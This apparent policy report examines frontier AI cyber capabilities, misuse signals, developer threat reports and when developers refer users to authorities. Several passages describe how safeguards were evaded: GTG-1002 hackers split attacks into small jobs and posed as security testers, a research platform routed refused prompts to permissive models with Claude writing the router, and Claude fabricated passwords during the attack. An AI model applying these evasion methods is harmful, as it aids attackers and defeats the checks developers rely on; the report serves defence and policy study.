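OpenAI sets its risk levels in its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, such as by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice.

A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

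In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity and described the decision as a precaution. It was the first time OpenAI had treated a model as High at launch. In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating.

Outside tests partly support the Critical rating. Zero Energy comes close to testing whether a model can attack a hardened target given only a goal, but its target was simulated. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, used 226 challenges based on real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none at the highest of four difficulty levels, so it is doubtful that Astra can reliably break into the best-protected systems.

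OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Irregular's results were different, which shows how much a headline score depends on which test is used. A government that receives only a developer's summary needs to know which tests the developer ran and which the model failed.

### Whether the tests apply to real attackers

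AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and the public version is harder to misuse. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can keep trying, so detecting their attempts also matters. OpenAI says it refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky and looks for patterns across their conversations. These safeguards probably stop many casual attackers, but by the time of its 2025 trends report, AISI had bypassed the protections on every system it had tested.

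The simulated networks also lack some defences that a well-run company would have. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main gaps in Zero Energy. The range had automated protection on its computers, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although it did not give them login details. The result therefore does not show whether the models could have broken in from outside.

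The test does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, whereas a security team might disconnect a real intruder within minutes. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The lack of defenders in the test is little reassurance to an organisation that has old software and nobody monitoring its network.

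Frontier models can break into real networks. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The tests provide less evidence about how much a model helps an unskilled attacker. No published trial appears to have compared how novices perform on a hacking task with and without a frontier model, as Hong and colleagues did for laboratory work. In April 2026 the British minister Liz Kendall told business leaders that models were starting to do work that "previously required rare expertise", according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. The test results make her claim plausible, but AISI did not measure how much the models it tested would help a human attacker.

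Reports from real incidents suggest that AI has so far helped attackers mainly with scale. The NCSC says that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Attackers can do a lot more damage without becoming more skilled if they can attack more targets. An attacker who succeeds against 1% of targets breaks into about one organisation after trying a hundred, and about ten after trying a thousand. If a model makes each attempt much less work, the number of victims can grow tenfold while the success rate stays the same. A person trying to make a biological weapon can't repeat the work nearly so easily. An uplift trial that measured only whether novices succeeded at one task would miss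 most of the effect of making more attempts.

### Whether attacks have increased

Between September 2025 and August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. In its review of the previous year, the agency counted 429 incidents that needed support and 204 that were nationally significant. These totals show no sign of an AI-driven surge before September 2026, although some of the fall could be due to changes in how the agency classifies incidents.

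The agency has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, beginning in September 2026. Organisations in several sectors described attackers using software that lets a model operate ordinary hacking tools, examine the results and adapt. Some of these attacks interrupted services or gave the intruders a foothold. This is the best official evidence that AI is already changing the threat, but it covers only about three months, and the available accounts include no figures. Some of the rise could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

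It is difficult to tell how much AI contributed to an individual attack. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions. The government has not named the tools or the attackers, and its investigation continues. A victim can see what an intruder did but usually not whether a person or a model chose each action. The model's developer may have a record of the conversation, as Anthropic did when it investigated the 2025 espionage campaign. Reliable counts of AI-assisted attacks will therefore depend partly on what developers disclose.

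Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, has become more worried about the scale of attacks. In April, according to Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*, he said that AI was not yet a national security threat, because the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities". By November he saw "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, according to a speech reported in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. He still maintained that AI had not invented new forms of attack. The original research that AISI saw in December makes it less safe to assume that this will remain true.

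### Attackers and defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview's help, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*. Mozilla had found 22 in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". In two British government pilots, frontier AI helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems.

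Defenders have some advantages. They can inspect their own source code, they don't need to hide, and fixing a flaw protects everyone who installs the update. Developers can also give defenders access to a model first, as Anthropic did when it initially offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including some of the largest software companies.

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Mozilla can act quickly because it has engineers who can repair its browser and a way to send updates to its users. A water company may learn about its flaws just as fast but take longer to fix them, because it may run equipment that its supplier no longer supports and that it can't easily take offline.

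Better models are therefore likely to widen the gap between organisations that can update quickly and those that can't. Haigh recommends addressing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and disconnecting old systems that nobody can properly maintain. Many organisations have failed for years to follow this familiar advice. In their case, attackers seem likely to benefit from the models before defenders do, even if the models eventually make software safer overall.

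### How long a warning stays useful

The developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban accounts and improve its filters. These measures don't work reliably for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computers. Users can often remove the model's trained refusals, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. In AISI's tests of two leading open-weight models, safeguards barely hindered the testers.

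AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model.

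A newer estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation, is close to the upper end of AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with the closed models on an index of cyber capability. The British and American governments have also jointly evaluated another open-weight model, Kimi K3, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

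OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the gap AISI found between frontier and open-weight models holds, a comparable open-weight model would appear between January and April 2027. AISI expects that comparable abilities may reach open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. The date is uncertain because AISI's comparison does not show whether open-weight developers can reproduce the large jumps in ability that began with Mythos Preview.

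The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. A warning about what a closed model can do is most useful while its developer still controls who can use it. If officials take three months to clear the warning for release, only one month of a four-month gap remains. AISI measures the gap from the closed model's release date, so a developer that briefs officials before launch gives them extra time.

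Different kinds of information also lose their value at different rates. A report that an attacker has found a way around one company's filters becomes less useful once the attacker can switch to a comparable model with no filters, while a report about an unfixed software flaw remains useful until users install the fix, whichever model the attacker has. As open-weight models catch up, developers will see a smaller share of misuse, and governments will depend more on evidence from victims and security companies.

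## What counts as a misuse signal

A misuse signal is anything a developer observes that suggests someone is using a model to cause harm, or could do so. It might be one alarming question, or a test result about a model that nobody has misused yet. Signals differ in who can act on them and how soon they go out of date. When misuse is rare, as with biological weapons, most of the conversations an automated filter flags are innocent, so people need to check a flag before the developer tells anyone else about the user.

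### Five kinds of signal

| Signal | What it contains | Who can act on it | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspicious user | Conversations, account and payment details, sometimes a name or employer | The developer, police, intelligence agencies | Days for the account, years for the person's identity |
| A pattern across accounts | Shared infrastructure, habits, targets or tools | Other AI developers, online platforms, security companies, intelligence agencies | Weeks to months |
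| A technical trace | Internet addresses, web domains, malware samples | Anyone who defends a network | Hours to months |
| A safeguard failure | A jailbreak, or a type of request that the filters miss | The developer, then others whose models may have the same weakness | Until developers fix it |
| A finding about what a model can do | A test result, or a task that someone completed with the model's help | Developers, government planners, defenders | Months, until better models arrive |

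The times are rough judgements from published cases, because nobody appears to have measured how quickly each kind of signal loses its value.

Information about a user is the most sensitive kind, and it can point to the wrong person. Customers' software uses a digital key to connect to a model, and criminals steal these keys. Anthropic explains in its September 2026 threat report that the criminals' activity then appears to come from the key's owner. One hacktivist who targeted European political parties and media worked for a month using only stolen keys. If a developer had reported the keys' owners to the police, it would have reported victims of the theft.

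Looking across accounts can prevent such mistakes. Anthropic found an account that had been used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. It traced the account's logins to relay computers that a group of banned accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller. More than a dozen unrelated customers had used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and only one of them had written the application. Shared infrastructure and habits can also persist after an account is banned, so other developers can look for them.

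Technical traces, which security professionals call indicators of compromise, are the easiest signals to use. A company can block a listed web address within minutes without knowing anything about AI. Many of these traces also fall within the legal category of cyber threat indicators. But attackers can easily change them. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic disrupted had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rewrite it until they no longer did. A malware sample from a group like that may be useless by the time defenders receive it.

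Testers and curious customers can find safeguard failures as well as malicious users can, and the developer can describe a failure to other companies without naming anyone. The same is true of findings about a model's capabilities, which come from real use as well as tests. Anthropic examined thousands of messages from a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, and estimated that Claude had given mainly clerical help. The estimate covers only two weak models because the company's classifiers block such work on its stronger ones.

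### From a flag to a disclosure

Detection often begins with a classifier, and what it catches depends on what its designers want to find. Anthropic designed its biological classifier to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The classifier therefore did little to stop two researchers working on venoms and toxins, which the company says was intentional.

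*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models that automatically block individual requests for prohibited activity, such as ransomware development. Security professionals who need help with work that attackers also do can apply to a verification programme.

Human reviewers then consider factors that a classifier can't assess well. In the chikungunya case, the classifier had blocked every exchange about the grant application. Anthropic still opened a fuller investigation after its first review because the research was worrying and a military institute was going to carry it out.

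Reviewers also need to decide which cases to take first. Guru and colleagues devised a score from 0 to 100 that adds ratings of how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the score zero. With addition, someone who builds working malware still scores above zero even if investigators can't find a victim. The score ranks cases for attention and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

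The researchers rated the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the rise. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the figures don't describe all misuse. Their more useful finding for detection is that the number of techniques a user tried was a weak guide to risk. Users who sought help moving through a network they had already entered scored about ten points above the average, partly because the score itself counts harm.

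A ban doesn't establish that the user was doing anything dangerous. Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers because they used Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, not because of their biology work. It also linked nine accounts to a Russian team developing a drone swarm, but the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A government that counted every banned account as a case of weapons misuse would greatly overestimate the problem.

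Developers also have to choose when to ban an account. Anthropic banned the chikungunya accounts at the end of its investigation, but in the 2025 espionage campaign it banned accounts as it found them. An early ban limits the harm, but it also alerts the user and ends conversations that investigators might have learned more from.

Investigators try to establish who is behind the accounts, what those users have achieved and which other services they use. OpenAI (2025) says it looks for patterns in an actor's behaviour instead of judging exchanges in isolation. An investigation can also start without a flag. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

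The developer decides what information each recipient should get. After finding a network of deceptive dating apps, Anthropic published some of the operators' web domains, told Apple and Google how the apps evaded their reviews, and told other AI developers how the operators had used their models. Developers can divide evidence about hacking or biology in the same way, so that each recipient gets only what it can use. Naming a user to the police is a separate decision with its own thresholds.

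### What developers don't see

All of these steps depend on the developer having some record of the conversation, and it has none when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an example from an influence operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The campaign appears to have gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the wider effort used locally run models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI learned this only because the same user later returned to have ChatGPT edit status reports.

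Zero data retention creates another gap because investigators can't read a conversation afterward, though an automated filter may still block a request as it arrives. People using the chikungunya platform continued to reach Claude through services with this arrangement after Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

When people split their work across several services, each company sees only part of it. The chikungunya platform's developer created a test using prompts that Claude normally refuses, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this routing system because the developer had presented it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. A strong filter can therefore leave the company that runs it with fewer misuse signals while the research continues on other services.

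The information developers see may be untrue. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that Russian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had asked its models to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. A chat log is good evidence of what a user typed but much weaker evidence of what they did. A developer that shares a chat log should separate what its own systems recorded from what the user claimed.

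### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any company.

Suppose 10 out of 10 million conversations about biology are malicious. A classifier catches 99% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

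| Stage | Malicious | Harmless | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the classifier | About 10 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After human review | About 9 | About 100 | About 1 in 12 |

The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but there are so many harmless conversations that these mistakes far outnumber the real cases. If a law required developers to report every flag automatically, an authority would receive about 10,000 reports, of which only 10 would concern malicious conversations. At ten minutes each, checking them would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year for one official. Even if developers reported only the flags their reviewers had kept, about eleven reports in twelve would concern harmless conversations.

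Reducing false flags would help far more than catching a larger share of the malicious conversations, since the classifier already finds almost all of those. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, only about 10 harmless conversations would be left after review alongside the 9 malicious ones, so nearly half of the remaining cases would be real.

The result also depends on how common misuse is. If 1,000 of the 10 million conversations were malicious, the same classifier and reviewers would leave about 890 real cases and 100 false ones. Hacking is much more common than attempts to make biological weapons, so an automatic reporting rule that works tolerably for hacking could overwhelm the officials who deal with biology with false reports.

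Real systems could do better or worse than this example. Reviewers may misjudge ambiguous science just as the classifier does, and would then keep more than 1% of the false alarms. But a real attacker would probably hold many conversations, which would give investigators more chances to notice the misuse and more evidence to compare.

The sensible response to a flagged conversation depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Software can reasonably block requests automatically, because a scientist whose request is wrongly blocked loses one answer. But a scientist who is wrongly reported could face a police investigation, so someone should first examine the case and look for evidence beyond the flagged conversation. Developers could still automate reports that contain no accusations, such as monthly totals of flags by subject.

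### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign in mid-September. The suspected Chinese state group behind it, which Anthropic labeled GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

The hackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude, which carried them out largely with open-source security tools. At its peak, the framework sent thousands of requests, several per second. The hackers got past the safeguards long enough to launch the campaign by keeping the jobs small and pretending to do defensive testing, but the sustained activity eventually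 triggered detection.

Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

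That estimate seems to leave out the preparation. People built the framework, and in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein called that the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. The hackers also had to check Claude's results because it exaggerated some and invented others, such as passwords that didn't work.

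Anthropic notified the authorities, industry partners and, where it judged appropriate, the affected organisations. In November it published a stage-by-stage account of the attack, without internet addresses, web domains or malware samples.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," and added that existing tools could detect the techniques. A consultant quoted by The Stack also criticised the lack of indicators. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared them with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with the company, but had not wanted to release them publicly.

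Much of this argument was about which kind of signal to publish. Anthropic had described how attackers got past its safeguards by posing as security testers, and how much of an attack its model could carry out. Both are useful to other developers and to governments. Beaumont wanted technical traces, which a company needs to protect its own network.

Klein's reply is reasonable for organisations with agreements. But a hospital or small manufacturer without one got nothing it could load into its security software, and outsiders can't check what Anthropic shared. The loss may have been modest in this case, because widely used tools leave few distinctive traces and some of the addresses would have been up to two months old by publication.

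Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know how often people had to intervene, where the model went wrong, and which tasks AI had actually sped up. Defenders need those details to judge what has changed, and a list of addresses wouldn't provide them. She also mentioned prompts and code samples, some of which could also help attackers.

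Guru and colleagues later gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, fewer than some users they rated as low risk. It was dangerous because its framework linked the techniques into a nearly continuous attack. A filter that checks one request at a time is poorly suited to detecting such sequences, and Anthropic says it is developing ways to detect them.

It is also possible that the hackers made little effort to hide. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model when it could build a private system, and suspected that the group wanted attention. Her explanation is speculative. But a group that built its own system would not appear in any developer's logs, so the campaigns developers discover may not be the most advanced.

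### Other threat reports

Anthropic's September 2026 report partly answers the criticism, because it lists technical indicators for several hacking cases. On biology, Anthropic knows of no earlier case of a private company publishing evidence of possible weapons-related misuse of its own platform. The company withholds the names of the institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could put them at risk. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that nobody could verify the company's claims. The complaint is fair, but publishing the names would have exposed scientists on the basis of an uncertain judgement.

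OpenAI's reports from February and June 2026 are mainly about fraud and influence operations, so they contribute little evidence on weapons or hacking, but they do show what a checkable report looks like. For example, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reproduces public posts from X and explains why OpenAI thinks two groups of accounts belonged together. Accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours, and all the accounts that quoted it dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. Outsiders can dispute this reasoning, which they can't do when the evidence is a blocked grant application that only Anthropic has read.

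OpenAI is also cautious about impact, noting in the February report that its main evidence of how much money scammers made is what they typed themselves, which it can't verify. In October, it shared information on the Russian and Iranian influence operations with the authorities, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. CNA reports that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved.

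Google can draw on a wider range of evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, combines what the company learns from its Gemini models with its own research and the work of Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins for victims. Google can therefore examine an attack from the victim's side, whichever model the attacker used. The report describes the first case Google had identified of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. Such an exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

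None of these reports can show how common misuse is, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are notable rather than typical.

### A student, a novelist, a tester and a vaccine researcher

A user's target reveals more about misuse than whether the user is a student. Students may ask how to break into a practice computer because capture-the-flag contests require that skill. But some hackers posed as students in such contests when they used Gemini, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*. Real students can also be attackers. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates, one of whom was being interviewed for a job in offensive hacking. A question about a practice machine is not worth reporting, but repeated attempts on a real company's network justify an investigation.

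A novelist who asks how a character might poison someone needs a convincing scene, but rarely a working method. If a model supplies the method because the request was for fiction, the developer has found a safeguard failure, even if the novelist is honest. The developer can fix the filter and warn other companies without mentioning the novelist. The novelist becomes a suspicious user only if there is further evidence, such as questions about how to buy the poison without leaving a record.

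Safety testers deliberately produce what looks like misuse. The GTG-1002 hackers gave the same explanation a real tester would, so the developer has to check such claims outside the conversation, as Anthropic's verification programme is meant to do. Professional credentials are not enough. An attacker linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that it had broken into and extorted. Written permission from the system's owner for particular targets and dates is better evidence than a job title or a record of past rewards.

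The vaccine researcher is the hardest case. The orthopoxvirus application proposed to find genes that help the virus evade the immune system, and to confirm that deleting one of them weakens it. A vaccine developer might want to know this, but so might someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the same ability. Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Using a covert reseller is only weak evidence of bad intent, since a scientist in a country without access to Claude has an ordinary reason to use one. The toxin researcher's instruction to keep descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national programme is a stronger warning sign, though it could also have an innocent explanation, such as protecting unpublished work.

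Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Such programmes would help a vaccine researcher whose university or company can vouch for the work. They would be less help with the chikungunya project, because the institution that could vouch for the scientists was itself a reason for concern.

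## When a developer tells the authorities about a user

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons, that some had received detailed answers, and that OpenAI had banned them without telling the authorities. US law let OpenAI decide whether to report them. OpenAI goes to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, a test that suits threats of violence better than slow work on a weapon. A legal duty to report could cover such work, but a broad duty would mostly produce reports about innocent people.

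### The ChatGPT queries

The investigation appeared on 25 July, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Its sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other leading AI companies. Pearl (2026) reports in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that ChatGPT gave its instructions "patiently", at a level suited to a high school student. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". Someone with an accurate answer still has to do the practical work, and most of the novices in the laboratory trial failed at it.

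OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk in summer 2025, before the questions came in, because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Employees kept finding worrying answers after the release, yet the company lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly didn't want to block health researchers, so they told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often. OpenAI told the Journal that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

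The users' intentions remain largely unknown. Pearl infers that they were real users, not testers, but notes that the Journal doesn't fully explain how OpenAI detected them. People asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions, and CybersecAsia says it is unclear whether those users were malicious or testing the systems. None of these accounts says how many of the banned users had tried to buy materials or had named a victim. Pearl places the questions in summer 2025, but The Decoder says they have continued since then.

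OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. Someone who plans to poison a relative could act within days, so the police would treat the case much like a threatened shooting, while someone who wants to grow a pathogen may need months and may not have chosen a target. A single count of "hundreds" combines these two situations, which may need different responses.

### OpenAI's test for a referral

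OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the steps that lead to a referral. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

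The written threshold for reporting a user used to be higher. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an earlier version that required "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The April version no longer specifies serious physical harm. It can also apply to users who never mention a target, a method or a time, though the harm still has to be imminent.

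A mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, between the two versions. *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, an oracore.dev opinion piece that draws on CBS News, reports that OpenAI had flagged and banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in 2025 but decided that it did not meet the standard for a referral. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry". The piece argues that OpenAI should stop waiting for harm to be imminent. The case looks easier in hindsight than it was, since nobody outside the company knows how many similar accounts were never followed by violence. Still, the attack came the year after the ban, so even for a shooting, the absence of an imminent threat was a poor sign of safety.

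OpenAI has since made many more referrals. It used to refer 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief digest of another Wall Street Journal report. Some employees wanted to alert the police more often, while the legal team stressed users' privacy. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the company later made more than 200 referrals in three months. The two figures may not count the same things, and OpenAI published no earlier total for comparison.

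| Type of exchange | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals by OpenAI about possible violence | July to September 2026 | More than 200 |
| Reports by OpenAI about child sexual abuse material or child endangerment | January to June 2026 | 126,597 |
| Emergency requests to OpenAI from governments | January to June 2026 | 28 |
| Emergency requests to OpenAI from governments | July to December 2025 | 10, one of which led OpenAI to disclose data |

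The figures for child safety and for emergency requests in 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. In an emergency request, an official asks the company for data about someone, whereas in a referral the company approaches the authorities. Emergency requests were rare, so for urgent threats OpenAI's decision to volunteer information seems to matter more than officials' decisions to ask for it.

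It is unclear how much the referrals achieve. OpenAI states that they help to disrupt violent plots, and cites two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention must have begun in June, before the quarter that OpenAI was counting. Rijo also points out that OpenAI did not break down the 200 referrals by country, type of threat or outcome, so they may include no cases about biological or chemical weapons.

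In October OpenAI announced further changes. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that ChatGPT will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and all users less detail about past mass attacks. The company also promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. It has not committed to publishing the number of referrals or the share that turned out to be mistaken, figures an outsider would need to judge whether its test works.

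### Why imminence is the wrong test for weapons work

A person who threatens a shooting may already own a gun, so there is little time between the decision and the attack. The police can often tell from the threat whom to protect, and if they wait for more evidence, they may be too late. An imminence test limits reports to cases in which a few hours matter, and excludes the much larger number of people who are angry or fantasising.

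Someone developing a weapon from scratch may need months to obtain materials, set up a workspace and learn the techniques. For most of that time, no attack would be imminent. Officials have their best chance to intervene while the person is still looking for equipment. By the time an attack was imminent, that chance would have passed, and the person might have stopped asking a chatbot for help.

The size of the possible harm also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see a 20% chance that one user will shoot five people this week, and a 0.1% chance that another will spend two years making a weapon that kills 10,000. The expected number of deaths is one for the first user and ten for the second, but a developer that reports only imminent threats would tell the police only about the first. If it judged by expected harm alone, it would report many harmless people, since 999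 of every 1,000 people like the second user would never hurt anyone. At those odds, a discreet check against existing intelligence and purchase records might be reasonable, but an arrest would not be.

In the United States it is a federal crime to develop or acquire a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt to do so, even if no attack is imminent. Police can therefore act much earlier than OpenAI's test would lead the company to call them. But asking how a weapon works is not usually a crime, so it is hard to recognise when a user has moved from curiosity to preparation.

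OpenAI's process seems better suited to assessing threats of violence than weapons science. Its policy lists weapons development among the uses it may prohibit, but the outside specialists it mentions for difficult referrals are mental health and behavioural experts. These experts can help judge whether an angry user is likely to act, but not whether a request about a virus makes scientific sense.

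Anthropic acted on a looser standard in the chikungunya case. It went to government authorities even though nothing suggested that an attack was near. The link to a military institute made this a matter for intelligence agencies more than for the police. Still, the case shows that a developer can share a serious concern without claiming that someone is about to be hurt.

### What US law allows

The main federal law on such disclosures is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from giving the contents to the government. Under the emergency exception in 18 U.S.C. 2702, a company may, but does not have to, disclose the contents if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay".

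OpenAI's test resembles this exception, probably because a company that waits for imminent harm has a ready legal defence. The exception is harder to apply to a weapons project that may take a year. A developer could argue that discovering such a project is an emergency because nobody knows how far along it is. That argument is strong if the user claims to have a dangerous agent already, but weak if the user has only asked a few worrying questions.

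A company may also share contents with the user's consent. ConductAtlas' *Safety and Legal Disclosure* summarises OpenAI's privacy policy as allowing disclosure to protect safety and prevent harm, but it is debatable whether someone who accepts a privacy policy has consented to this. Another exception covers contents that a company came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. This exception fits poorly when the company found the conversation with a classifier built to look for such conversations.

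It is also doubtful whether the Act covers chatbots at all. Congress wrote it for services such as email, in which a company carries messages between people. A chatbot user writes to the company's own system, so the company may count as the recipient, and a recipient is generally free to pass on what it receives. The Act also covers companies that store or process data for the public, which describes a chatbot better. But it protects that data only if the company may not look at the contents for purposes other than storage or processing, and some developers use conversations to train new models.

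If the Act doesn't apply, federal law restricts developers much less, and users must rely mainly on state privacy laws and the company's own promises. If it does, a developer that discloses conversations without a valid exception risks a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer will assume that it applies. Congress could make developers much less cautious by stating what they may disclose about suspected weapons work, even if it didn't require them to report anything.

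### Searches on the government's behalf

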